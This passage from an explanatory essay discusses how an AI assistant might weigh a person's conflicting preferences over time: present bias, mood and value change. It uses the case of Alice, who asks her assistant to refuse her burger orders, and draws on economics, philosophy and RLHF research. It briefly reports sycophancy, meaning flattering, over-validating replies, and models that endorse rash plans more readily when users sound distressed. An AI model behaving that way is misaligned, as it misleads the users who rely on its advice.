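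A steep discount rate is also easy to confuse with an inconsistent one. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, a 2014 review, notes that hyperbolic discount rates correlate with many unhealthy habits. Someone with a steep rate may care little about the distant future and may say so at any time of day. Alice's case is different because she objected in advance.

### People who see the reversal coming

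Economists distinguish naive people, who do not foresee that their preference will reverse, from sophisticated people, who do. Ten days ahead, a naive person plans to wait for the 100, but takes the 50 when the time comes. A sophisticated person knows they would do the same and may ask the payer to withdraw the offer of 50. If they can't arrange that, they too will take the 50, but they won't be surprised.

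*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes two people who would both rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. The naive one takes a route that passes a doughnut shop and gives in when she gets close, while the sophisticated one chooses a different route. An algorithm that inferred preferences by assuming people are rational and their preferences stay consistent over time could not explain the naive person's route, because it is a poor one whichever place she prefers.

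*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also describes resolute people, who keep to the preferences they had at the start even after those preferences would have changed. It proves that naive, sophisticated and resolute people all behave the same way if they discount exponentially, so the differences between them matter only when preferences can reverse.

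Alice's January instruction is what a sophisticated person would leave, but most people are less far-sighted. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) cites several lines of evidence that people know about their present bias but underestimate it. It also proves that, in the worst case, people who underestimate their bias do no better than people who are unaware of it. So if someone has never told their assistant to refuse them anything, the assistant cannot infer that they would approve in advance of everything they later ask for.

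### Lowering β for a suspect comparison

Horter and colleagues try to deal with biases in RLHF by setting β separately for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge reads the question, the two answers and the person's choice, and estimates the probability p that a bias influenced the choice. They then set

β = logistic(c(τ − p)),

where τ is a threshold and c controls how sharply β falls as p passes it. In their larger experiment, τ was 0.4 and c was 30. A comparison with a p of 0.2 gets a β of about 0.998, while one with a p of 0.6 gets about 0.002. Training on a comparison with such a low β hardly changes the scores, so the effect is almost the same as deleting it. The method does not try to guess what the person would have chosen without the bias.

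The main example is a famous question by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is a bright philosophy graduate who, as a student, cared deeply about discrimination. Is she more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement? Most people choose the second, but it can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who answers correctly gives especially useful feedback, and their β stays high because p depends on the answer they chose. In a small experiment, a model trained with β based on the chosen answer was right 54.6 per cent of the time. With β based only on the question, it was right 9.4 per cent of the time, about as often as with a fixed β.

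For the larger experiment, Horter and colleagues used about 29,000 questions, each with a sound answer and a biased one, designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. They labelled the biased answer as preferred more often than the sound one, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a small language model, Mistral-7B. Before this training, the model gave the sound answer to 42.4 per cent of the test questions, which is worse than random guessing.

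| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers with fixed β | Sound answers with adjustable β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When only a quarter of the training labels favoured the sound answer and the rest favoured the biased one, the model trained with a fixed β almost never gave the sound answer. Under the choice formula, if people choose the biased answer 75 per cent of the time and β is 1, the best-fitting score for that answer is about 1.1 points higher than the score for the sound one. The next stage of training pushes the language model towards whichever answer scores higher, so it ends up giving the biased answer almost every time. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 failed just as badly, because lowering a fixed β changes the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher.

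The adjustable β works only if the judge can recognise the bias. For 21 kinds of bias, the judge identified the biased answer more than 85 per cent of the time, and the share of sound answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For four other kinds, the judge did little better than chance, and the share rose by at most one point. The judge could also be consistently wrong about a whole type of bias, so Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each type to find where to reverse its verdicts. They also used questions with known answers to choose τ and c.

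A more accurate judge would need less correction. On a smaller and different set of questions, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking identified the biased answer 98 per cent of the time. But the experiment favoured the method in two ways that a better judge would not change. The researchers assigned the feedback labels by formula instead of collecting them from people, and this made every label either sound or biased. Real choices mix bias with mood, taste and ignorance, so they may be harder to sort into those two groups.

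The questions also had right answers. Probability theory settles the Linda question, and most people who follow the argument can see their mistake. There is no comparable standard for how much an evening's pleasure is worth against a risk of illness in twenty years. A judge that gave Alice's request a high p would be relying on some view about that, even if nobody had written it down.

### Who decides what counts as a bias?

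Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but they say they do so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable in the case of Linda, but in other cases an experiment can show that something affects people's choices without showing that it shouldn't.

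Armstrong illustrates this in *Normative assumptions* with three variations on anchoring. In the first, people hear a random number before they say what they would pay for a product. In the second, the seller either insults or compliments them. The third is the same as the second, except that people know the whole exchange, including their decision, will be broadcast to the world. Suppose that in all three cases, one version of the treatment leads people to offer $3 less than the other. Armstrong still considers the first a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second somewhere in between.

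Armstrong did not run these experiments, and the example does not depend on them. Nobody thinks a random number affects what a product is worth to them, but people do care about their dignity and reputation. He concludes that rationality is mainly a theory about what *shouldn't* matter. A later essay, *Three anchorings*, adds the case of people paying less for disgusting chocolate than for delicious chocolate, which everyone would call a preference.

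Another of his essays, *Anchoring vs taste a model*, proposes a way to tell biases from preferences. In its example, someone offers £3 instead of £1 for a chocolate bar after watching a film scene that showed either a wheel landing on £100 or nuts in the bar. When they think about what the bar is worth, they consider the nuts but not the wheel. Armstrong suggests assuming that factors people leave out of their own picture of the situation are not part of what they value. This gives the right result for the chocolate, but, as he says, it is an assumption. It could fail if a customer offers a rude seller less without noticing why, but on reflection is glad they did.

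Even losing money does not prove that someone is biased. Economists often argue against circular preferences by describing a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive to the person but leave them poorer. A comment on *Normative assumptions* points out that a person who enjoyed making the trades would be paying for entertainment. The AI can't call the trades a mistake without knowing what the person cares about, which is what it is trying to learn.

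### Discarding only demonstrable mistakes

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2008), the economists Bernheim and Rangel propose a stricter test for overruling a choice. They start by respecting all of a person's choices. One option is better for the person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, the rule doesn't rank the options.

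Ignoring noise, the person's valuation of the keyboard ranges from $18.75 to $43.50 as the number they hear goes from 0 to 99. They would always buy at $15 and never at $50, so the rule gives a clear answer at both prices. At $30, they would buy after hearing a high number but not after hearing a low one, so the rule doesn't give a clear answer.

Bernheim and Rangel then allow evidence to narrow the range. They would discard a choice if the person misunderstood their options, for example because they overlooked some, forgot relevant facts or wrongly predicted the results. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although the traffic comes from the right. Nobody infers that they wanted to be hit, and we learn more about their wishes from what they do when they notice the traffic. A mistake, in this sense, is a choice that a person makes while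 misunderstanding their options and that contradicts what they choose when they understand them.

The evidence could come from the person's own account, from a test of what they knew, or from neuroscience. In the keyboard case, someone would have to show that hearing the number interferes with how the person works out what the keyboard is worth. Choices made after hearing a number would then be discarded, leaving the original $25. The merit of the proposal is that critics have to show that something went wrong in how the person understood the options before discarding a choice, and can't discard it merely because it looks foolish to them. The person's other choices then replace it.

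### The patient self and the impatient self

The proposal helps less with present bias. Someone who takes 50 units today instead of 100 in five days may know both amounts and both dates. If they would choose the 100 when both dates are pushed back equally, they do not discount at a steady rate, but this does not show which of the two choices is wrong.

Bernheim and Rangel describe a disagreement about which choice to trust. Some people trust the earlier choice because it was made before temptation was at work. Others trust the later one because they think people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them, and think about it too abstractly from a distance. A record of the choices can't show which view is right, so calling only the later choice biased is a value judgment in favor of the patient self.

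The person's decision about which self should prevail would tend to depend on when they made it. If they decided in advance, they would again be choosing from a distance, so they would tend to favour the patient self for the same reasons as in the original plan. If they decided again on the day, they would tend to favour the impatient self.

A formal result in the same paper seems to favour the earlier self. If we count only the plans that a person commits to in full at a single moment, the best plan is the one they prefer at the very start. This is because nobody can choose their own past, so a person's later choices do not reveal how they would weigh it. Their later selves might care enough about the past to agree with the first one, so their choices never count decisively against its plan. This is a rather weak reason, and it would hardly persuade someone who disagrees with the plan when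 the time comes to follow it.

Carroll and colleagues give an example in which many people will sympathize with both evaluations. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and does not want her AI personal trainer to nudge her. Once she has started exercising, she wants it to nudge her even when she is tired. They warn that nudging her could be paternalistic, even if the energetic Diana seems like her higher self, because tired Diana may be right to want to be left alone.

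Some research suggests that reasoning errors cause much of people's impatience about money. In *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2023) found that hyperbolic choices were associated with inconsistent answers and with people's uncertainty about their decisions. The pattern grew stronger when the researchers made the problems more complex, and it appeared almost unchanged in similar calculations that involved no delay. They conclude that such mistakes could make people look hyperbolic even if they discounted exponentially.

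Enke and Graeber also found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. If a person doubts their impatient choice and welcomes advice, helping them be patient is not paternalistic. But confusion can distort choices about distant rewards as well as near ones, so these findings do not prove that the patient answer is always right. The findings also concern sums of money, whereas Alice's choice of dinner does not involve a difficult calculation.

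### Alice and the food twenty minutes away

Alice's January rating of −10 can be split into a pleasure worth +10 and a later harm worth −50 that she thinks is 40 per cent likely: 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −10. Suppose that on the evening in March she gives everything after that night only a quarter of its usual weight. The expected harm shrinks from −20 to −5, so the meal is now worth +5 to her. In January, the pleasure and the harm were both in the future, so discounting them by the same factor would not have changed which was larger.

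There is no false belief for the assistant to correct, but it could ask whether Alice would like to schedule the same meal for next Thursday. If she would, the food being close is probably not what changed her mind. If she wants it tonight but not next Thursday, the food being close is a likely cause, though her mood tonight could have the same effect. The assistant should then remind her of the January instruction and ask whether that is a good enough reason to set it aside.

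She may well say that it isn't. She would then hold the same view in March as in January about what should matter, and the assistant could follow the January instruction without deciding for her that patience is better. It could also suggest a healthier meal that would arrive just as quickly, so that the burger no longer has the advantage of arriving sooner. If she had never given the January instruction, the assistant should order the food, because wanting a treat tonight more than next week is ordinary and she would not have asked anyone to protect her from it.

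Alice may instead say that tonight does matter more, and that in January she undervalued enjoying herself. She may be right, but she is saying this with the food twenty minutes away, which is the situation her instruction was meant for. The assistant can decline this one order, explain why, and offer to cancel the instruction tomorrow if she still wants to. This gives her earlier judgment the benefit of the doubt for one evening, and she can still order the burger herself.

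## What if one of them was made in a passing emotional state?

In the third version of Alice's story, she has her facts right, and she would want the burger tonight even if it took two hours to arrive. She has had a bad day, and the food matters more to her while she is upset than it did in January. The feeling will probably pass by tomorrow.

### How a feeling changes what a person wants

The usual definition of a visceral factor, from the economist George Loewenstein's *Out of Control* (1996), is a state that feels good or bad in itself, usually bad, and changes how much a person wants other things. Hunger, pain, craving, moods and emotions all qualify. Visceral factors come and go with circumstances, such as how long ago someone last ate, while tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection, and the change tends to last.

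Whether Alice would be better off with different tastes is a philosophical puzzle, but she would almost certainly rather not be upset. An assistant can therefore try to help with the feeling itself, which would make no sense if her request came from her values.

As a feeling grows stronger, it narrows a person's attention to whatever would relieve it, to the present moment and to their own needs. Cocaine users have reported that sleep, money and the people they love lose all significance during a binge. People cope well with milder feelings. Someone who is slightly sleepy sensibly goes home early, while someone who is extremely sleepy may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. So the presence of a feeling alone is a poor reason to dismiss an evaluation.

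Loewenstein offered this account partly as a rival to the discounting formulas economists use to explain present bias. Those formulas depend only on delay, so they do not explain why shops pump the smell of baking into malls, or why children waiting for the better of two treats found it harder to wait when they could see *either* one. Seeing the better treat should have helped them hold out, but it probably made them hungrier. Hunger makes a person impatient about food, but probably does not change their choices about money.

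### The gap between hot and cold

People who are calm, or "cold", underestimate how much a "hot" state will change what they want. Psychologists call this an empathy gap, because people can find their own future selves as hard to understand as strangers. In one study, a majority of pregnant women said they wanted to avoid anaesthesia during childbirth, but most changed their minds once labour began, including women who had given birth before. None of the women changed their minds before labour, although a discounting formula would predict some reversals as the date approached.

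People in a hot state also misjudge what they will want in a cold one. Hungry shoppers buy too much, and someone with a fever on Monday might cancel Thursday's appointments but be well by Wednesday.

It also affects memory. When a researcher asked people about a past pain, 41 per cent could not recall the sensation at all, and nobody could feel it again by remembering it. Loewenstein thinks this may explain why some victims of Stalin's terror felt so guilty years after betraying friends. Their interrogators had kept them awake or made them stand for hours. This seemed mild in retrospect, and they could no longer understand why they had given in.

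### Projection bias in numbers

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, turned the empathy gap into a formula. If a person is now in state s′ and will later be in state s, their prediction of how much they will value something, c, is

ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′).

Here u(c, s) is what c will really be worth to them in the later state, and u(c, s′) is its worth in their present state. The number α runs from 0, for a perfect forecast, to 1, for someone who expects to feel exactly as they do now. In between, people foresee the direction of the change but underestimate its size.

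Suppose the burger is worth −10 to Alice when she is calm and +5 when she is upset, and that her α is 0.4. In January, she predicts that on a bad day it will be worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × (−10) = −1. She expects a bad day to weaken her objection but not reverse it. On the bad day, she predicts that it will be worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 5 = −4 once she is calm. She knows she would object tomorrow, but underestimates how strongly.

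The bias does more damage when a decision is hard to undo. Imagine a tent that costs $220 and will last for 100 days of use, each worth $2 to the buyer on average. The tent is worth $20 less than it costs. But on a sunny day, when camping seems worth $3 a day, a buyer with the same α expects 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = $2.40 a day, or $240 in total, and buys it. On a gloomy day the same buyer would undervalue the tent and not buy it, but could come back later. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that when buying is easier than returning, people end up buying too much. The same would apply to an assistant that carries out every request immediately, because a single strong mood would be enough to commit the person.

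### The snack experiment

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam to measure both directions of the gap. Each person chose between fruit and less healthy snacks (chocolate bars, crisps and coated nuts) for delivery a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The researchers told them at which of these two times the snack would arrive. The table gives the share who chose an unhealthy snack.

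| | Chose when hungry | Chose after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery when hungry | 78% | 56% |
| Delivery after lunch | 42% | 26% |

People took their future hunger into account, as expecting to be hungry raised the share of unhealthy choices by 33 percentage points on average. But being hungry when choosing also raised it by 19 points, even though that hunger would be long gone when the snack came. If we treat these percentages as rough measures of value, and assume that people chose accurately when their current and future hunger matched, α is about 0.3 for people who were hungry when choosing and 0.4 for those who had just eaten.

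A week later, the researchers let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had chosen fruit took an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Hunger made switching to an unhealthy snack more likely, but even among people who made both choices just after lunch, the share choosing an unhealthy snack rose from 26 to about 70 per cent. These people could tell from their current appetite how they would feel in a week, so Read and van Leeuwen attribute the change to present bias rather than an empathy gap.

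A record of the snacks alone would therefore mix two sources. The researchers could separate them only because they varied the times of the first choice and the delivery independently. They also used time of day as a stand-in for hunger, so late-afternoon tiredness may explain part of the effect.

### Strained raters

Passing states may also affect the people whose judgments train AI. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under lasting psychological strain come to prefer replies that validate feelings immediately and unconditionally and postpone practical advice. The strain could come from comparing replies to prompts about abuse or suicide, or carry over from labelling violent material if the same workers do both jobs.

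Suppose a fraction f of the comparisons come from strained raters, and strain raises a rater's chance of picking the validating reply by δ. The overall chance then rises from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels does not average out this bias.

A reward model fitted to these labels would score the validating reply about 0.12 higher than before. The last stage of training then multiplies the odds of that reply by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured f or δ.

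Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters prefer validation more as they see more distressing content.
- The resulting models validate more when a prompt concerns trauma or loneliness, but not when it asks for facts. A general drift towards a warm tone would affect both.
- Models trained with different groups of raters differ most on distressing prompts.
- Affected models offer more validation relative to practical redirection.
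- When someone mentions suicidal thoughts, affected models are more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

Their proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts and measure features such as how early the validation comes. A pilot would test these measures on three successive training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. But even a clear pattern would not prove that strained raters caused it. A company may have made its model warm on purpose, a voice feature may make it seem warmer, later training or instructions may have changed its tone, or users may read feelings into it. Checking the first prediction would be the most direct test, but it requires rating records that companies keep private.

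Rater-state bias is still a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that strain has changed RLHF ratings. Ordinary people also like validation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering, agreeable replies about 9 per cent higher in quality than other replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A model that validates too much is therefore weak evidence that its raters were under strain.

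If strained raters do prefer validation, they may be right to. Loewenstein suggests that people in pain or afraid are better at understanding others in the same state, so a distressed rater may know better than a calm one what a distressed user could bear to read. Most participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) thought empathy suited personal and emotional conversations but got in the way of practical tasks. One doubted that it would be good for a chatbot to take sides in a marital dispute. The danger is that a reward model will apply distressed people's preferences to everyone, or score responses by how much they comfort people rather than how much they help.

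### What experiments have measured so far

The most direct test would be to have the same people compare the same replies twice, once when upset and once when calm. Several recent experiments involve both emotions and judgments of AI, but they test other things.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall an important emotional experience and discuss it for five minutes with either a person or an AI. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for an AI. Expectations evidently affect such ratings, but the experiment did not compare emotional people with calm ones. In *From Dyads to Groups* (2026), 150 participants recalled something that had made them angry or afraid before talking to one AI or several, so it compared AI set-ups rather than moods.

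Participants in *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) only imagined their situation, for example a crashing computer at the end of a rough day. If calm people are bad at predicting how they would act when upset, imagining a mood is a poor substitute for having one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) recorded real feelings daily for 28 days, but after each conversation, so the conversation may have caused the mood. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulated raters and assumed, rather than measured, that each point of mood on a ten-point scale changes their performance by 6 per cent.

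A later change of mind is not good evidence that the first evaluation came from a passing mood. When eight people in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* reconsidered their ratings of AI answers, they mostly lowered their trust. They said this was because they had checked the answers, not because time had passed.

There is better evidence of how a user's distress affects the AI. In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial models with simulated users who described rash plans. One plan was to quit an office job and write full time, with about 500 followers and $75 a month from writing. Some users gave only the facts, while others gave the same facts over the same number of messages but also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation.

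On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' endorsement of the plans averaged 18.6 when the user expressed no emotion and 31.5 when the user was distressed. The increase was significant for every model except Claude Opus 4.8, one of the six tested. The scale also counted praise and a supportive tone, so part of the increase may be kindness, which a distressed person should get. But if the rest is real encouragement, these models give a passing mood more influence when they should help the person look past it.

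### Should an AI trust the calm self?

A simple rule would be to follow whichever evaluation the person made while calm. One argument for it is that acting on a mood that may last only an evening can have consequences for years. People also often regret what they did while emotional, and the snack experiment shows that people in one state are bad at predicting what they will want in another.

Later regret doesn't settle which evaluation to trust. Someone who has forgotten how strong a feeling was may judge their past self too harshly, as the former prisoners seem to have done. Regret also depends on when one asks. Someone might regret resigning in a fury the next morning and be proud of it a year later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of events by the preferences the person has at some fixed later time, but it leaves open how to elicit that judgment and which parts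 of the past the person may revise.

Poor forecasting is also a reason to doubt evaluations made in a calm state. The pregnant women who planned to do without anaesthesia were calm when they made the forecast that turned out wrong. Calm outsiders also misjudge illness. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who were not patients predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56.

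Feelings can also carry information. Pain signals damage, so parents of children who cannot feel it have to watch them constantly. Fear of a partner may be the first sign that the partner is dangerous. A tenant who is angry at a landlord for leaving the heating broken has a reason to complain that will still hold tomorrow, though the tenant may regret the wording of an email sent tonight. Grief can express how much someone mattered, so a person who cancels a party after a death isn't making a mistake that a calmer person would correct.

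Calm judgment also involves feeling. *Valence & Normativity*, an essay on how the brain assigns value, argues that reflection consists of more thoughts, each with its own quick sense of good or bad, rather than being a separate faculty. These quick senses rest on innate drives such as hunger. If that is right, a calm evaluation deserves more weight when the person has considered more of what matters, not simply because they felt less. A calm person who has never considered what the pain will be like has left out something important.

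Read and van Leeuwen suggest instead going by the preferences the person will have when the consequences arrive. Anaesthesia relieves pain during labour, so a woman's evaluation during labour should carry a lot of weight. A hungry person choosing a snack to eat after lunch should go by what they usually want after lunch.

Alice will eat the burger while she is upset, but she will live with the risk to her health mostly when she is calm. In January, she put the pleasure at +10 and the expected harm at −20, for a total of −10. Her mood could have raised the total to +5 in two ways, and she would make the same request in both. The food might really comfort her, so that the pleasure is now worth +25 and the harm is still −20. In that case, the standard favours ordering it. Or the pleasure might still be worth +10, but her attention has narrowed and she counts the harm as only −5. Under the standard,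 the harm counts in full, so the total returns to −10 and the standard favours refusing.

### Instructions for a later self

Some people try to decide in advance which evaluation they will act on. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Read and van Leeuwen point out that he did not suffer from an empathy gap, because he knew what he would want and chose to overrule it.

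Psychiatry has a modern version of this. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person records while well which treatments they would accept or refuse in a crisis. A self-binding directive also asks doctors to follow it even if the person objects at the time. For example, someone with bipolar disorder might list the signs that a manic episode is starting, such as hardly sleeping and spending heavily, and ask to be admitted to hospital when they appear.

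*Reasons for Endorsing or Rejecting Self-Binding Directives in Bipolar Disorder* (Gergel and colleagues, 2021) analysed the written answers of 565 people with bipolar disorder in a British survey, and about four in five supported such directives. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Opponents worried about how the directives would work in practice and whether they would violate human rights, and some considered their thinking during an episode to be valid. People are more likely to fill in a survey when they are well, so the results probably reflect mainly the views they hold when well, which is also when they would write a directive.

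A person who is well may underestimate how frightening it is to be held in hospital against their will, so the empathy gap is another reason for caution. They may also later object for a reason unrelated to the illness, such as a side effect they discovered after writing the directive. Someone therefore has to judge whether the signs listed in the directive are present and whether it still fits the case. Directives about dementia raise a further problem because the person may never return to their earlier view.

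An assistant is less able than a doctor to make that judgment, since it may have only a few messages to go on, and being upset is not a manic episode. But Alice also asked for much less in January. She told the assistant not to order certain food, and she can still order it herself.

### Alice after a bad day

The assistant should ask Alice what happened that day before it discusses the burger. If she wants to talk, the feeling may ease and she may drop the request. If her answer suggests that she is in danger, the assistant should address that first.

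If she still wants the food, the assistant should remind her that she asked it to refuse on any day, and decline to place the order. It can't tell whether the burger would comfort her or whether she has lost sight of the risk, and she gave the January instruction for evenings when she might not be able to tell either. If refusing is a mistake, she loses a little comfort and has to order the food herself. The assistant could also offer to order something warm and filling without the same risk.

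The assistant should bring up the instruction again when she is calm, because January Alice may have misjudged what bad days are like. With an α of 0.4, she expected the burger to be worth −1 on such a day, but it turned out to be worth +5. The assistant can tell her what she said that evening, which she may have partly forgotten, and ask whether she wants to make an exception for days like that. If she does, it should order the burger the next time she is miserable. If she had never given the instruction, it should have ordered the food that evening, since people can choose their own dinner even when they are in a bad mood.

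## What if the person's values have changed?

In the fourth version of Alice's story, her judgment is sound, but she has come to care more about meals with her friends. In January she rated a fast-food dinner with them at +10 for the evening and −20 for the expected harm, for a total of −10. She still rates the harm at −20, but she now rates the evening at +25, for a total of +5.

### Do values really change?

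Some economists would say that this version misdescribes Alice. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, don't change from year to year and are the same for everyone. They explained apparent changes of taste by changes in information, costs and experience. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of music learns to get more enjoyment out of each hour, but wanted that enjoyment all along. Stigler and Becker might say that Alice has always wanted companionship, and that months of dinners have made her better at getting it.

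Explanations like this are often right. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a cheap ticket to a theme park for when he is ninety. Erik loves rollercoasters now but will probably hate them by then. He should turn the ticket down, because he wants physical pleasure at both ages and only its source changes. Pettigrew's brother jokingly made the mistake of judging a future pleasure by his current tastes. He refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it.

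The trouble is that such an explanation is always available. An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker ruled out changes of taste by definition, relabelling them as changes in accumulated experience, or "consumption capital". Pettigrew asks what stays constant when someone comes to value obedience over independence. His best candidate is getting whatever one endorses at the time, which suggests judging each moment of a life by the person's values at that moment.

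He rejects that rule because of cases like Chinara's. While she writes her novel, she will badly want to have written one, but once it is finished, she will no longer care much. The rule assigns the novel no value because she never has what she wants at the time she wants it. Yet it is hardly irrational to work towards something you value.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List offer a model in which something stays fixed but values still change. Every option has many properties, and only some of them move a person at a given time. If M is the set of properties that currently move the person, and M(x) is the set of those that option x has, then

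the person prefers x to y exactly when M(x) ranks above M(y),

where the ranking of sets of properties never changes. Suppose Alice can have grilled fish alone, which is good for her health, or a burger with her friends, which is good company. Her fixed ranking puts company above health, and health above neither. In January only health moves her, so she prefers the fish. By March company moves her too, and she prefers the burger.

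Alice knew in January that her friends would be at the dinner. She has learned nothing new since, but their presence has begun to matter to her. What she cares about has changed, and correcting her beliefs would not reverse that. But if both properties already mattered to her in January and only their relative importance has shifted, then the ranking itself has changed, which the basic model rules out.

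### Why no correction picks a winner

With the other versions of Alice, the assistant could show her the evidence, ask about the same meal next Thursday, or wait for her mood to pass. None of these would change either January Alice's answer or March Alice's.

Pettigrew explains why values are harder to reconcile than beliefs. Someone deciding for a group can use their own best estimate of the facts, provided they have considered what the others know, because everyone is trying to form true beliefs about the same facts. But the others could fairly complain if that person used only their own values. A person's past and future selves are like the other members of the group. March Alice's beliefs already reflect what January Alice knew, but her values do not reflect January Alice's values in the same way.

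If there were objective facts about what is worth caring about, values could be corrected like beliefs, and the later self might have learned something the earlier self had missed. But to settle Alice's case, those facts would have to determine how much an evening with friends is worth compared with a given risk of illness, and the answer would have to be the same for everyone. Pettigrew finds a view this strong implausible.

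Alice could also consult her meta-preferences, meaning her preferences about which preferences to have. This helps some people. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness and doesn't value jokes, but he wishes he valued them a little, so he has a reason to spend time with a wittier friend. But meta-preferences often change along with the preferences they concern. In January, Alice was glad that she put her health first, and in March she is glad that she doesn't. To choose between these meta-preferences, she would need a further preference about them, which could also have changed.

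### The idealist and the poet

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example of someone who foresees a change in his values. A young socialist Russian nobleman will inherit large estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he has seen other young socialists lose their ideals. He therefore signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to, which he does in middle age.

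Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Parfit thought the wife should still refuse, because the man now asking is not, in an ethically important sense, the man she made the promise to. Alice's assistant is in a similar position, since Alice no longer has the values she had when she gave it the instruction.

But much of the sympathy for the nobleman's younger self may come from thinking that the peasants ought to have his land, which would feed them. If he had instead been a young snob who made his wife promise never to let him give anything to the peasants, and had grown kinder with age, few people would want her to keep the promise. So the story does not show that earlier values have authority merely because the person foresaw losing them.

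Carroll and colleagues adapt another of Parfit's examples, in which the later self attracts more sympathy. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life, and in their model he would rate each further period of it at −10. An assistant that judged everything by his original ambition would get him to become a poet and remain one, however miserable he was.

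A rule that always favours the earlier self gives the wrong answer in Derek's case and, if Parfit is right about the nobleman, a rule that always favours the later self gives the wrong answer in his.

### Whose values should count?

The simplest answer is to follow the values the person has now, since that is who is making the decision. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for a person to decide what to do partly on the basis of what he wanted ten years ago. But the same rule lets people ignore the values they will have later. A young man who valued only excitement could spend his pension on theme-park tickets for his nineties, even if he would no longer want them by then.

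Another option is to use the values the person will have when they live with the result. This gives the right answer for Erik's ticket, and it resembles the standard that Read and van Leeuwen proposed for hunger. But when a choice also shapes the values by which the person will judge it, their later approval is weak evidence that they chose well. Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she does not wait, she will love the child she has and be glad she had that one instead of another, but that is a poor reason not to wait.

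*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) uses a numerical example to show how "I'll be glad I did it" can mislead even someone who already wants to do it. In the example, a person is deciding whether to adopt a child, and the table gives the value they would put on life with and without the child at each point.

| | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 120 | 128 |
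| After adopting | 8 | 12 |
| After not adopting | 120 | 128 |

They prefer parenthood both before and after the decision, whether or not they adopt. But they would rate their life at 12 if they adopted, and at 120, with slight regret, if they didn't. When they say they would be glad they adopted, they are comparing 12 with 8, the ratings they would give the two lives after adopting. The comparison that matters for their future is between 12 and 120, the ratings they would give whichever life they actually had.

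Even with the right comparison, a rule based only on the later self's evaluations makes it too easy to abandon one's values. If someone could learn to love an oppressive society more easily than they could reform it, then under this rule they should learn to love it. When people do this in milder cases, we accuse them of selling out.

Past commitments may deserve some weight too. Pettigrew's example is Blandine, who spent years practising instruments and giving up time with friends to express emotion through music. Two weeks ago she lost interest, and she now wants to study particle physics. She receives a university offer and an invitation to join a band on the same day. The sacrifices her earlier selves made for music helped her get the university place. Pettigrew compares her to a young woman whose late grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped she would go to university.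 The young woman could reasonably let that tip a close decision.

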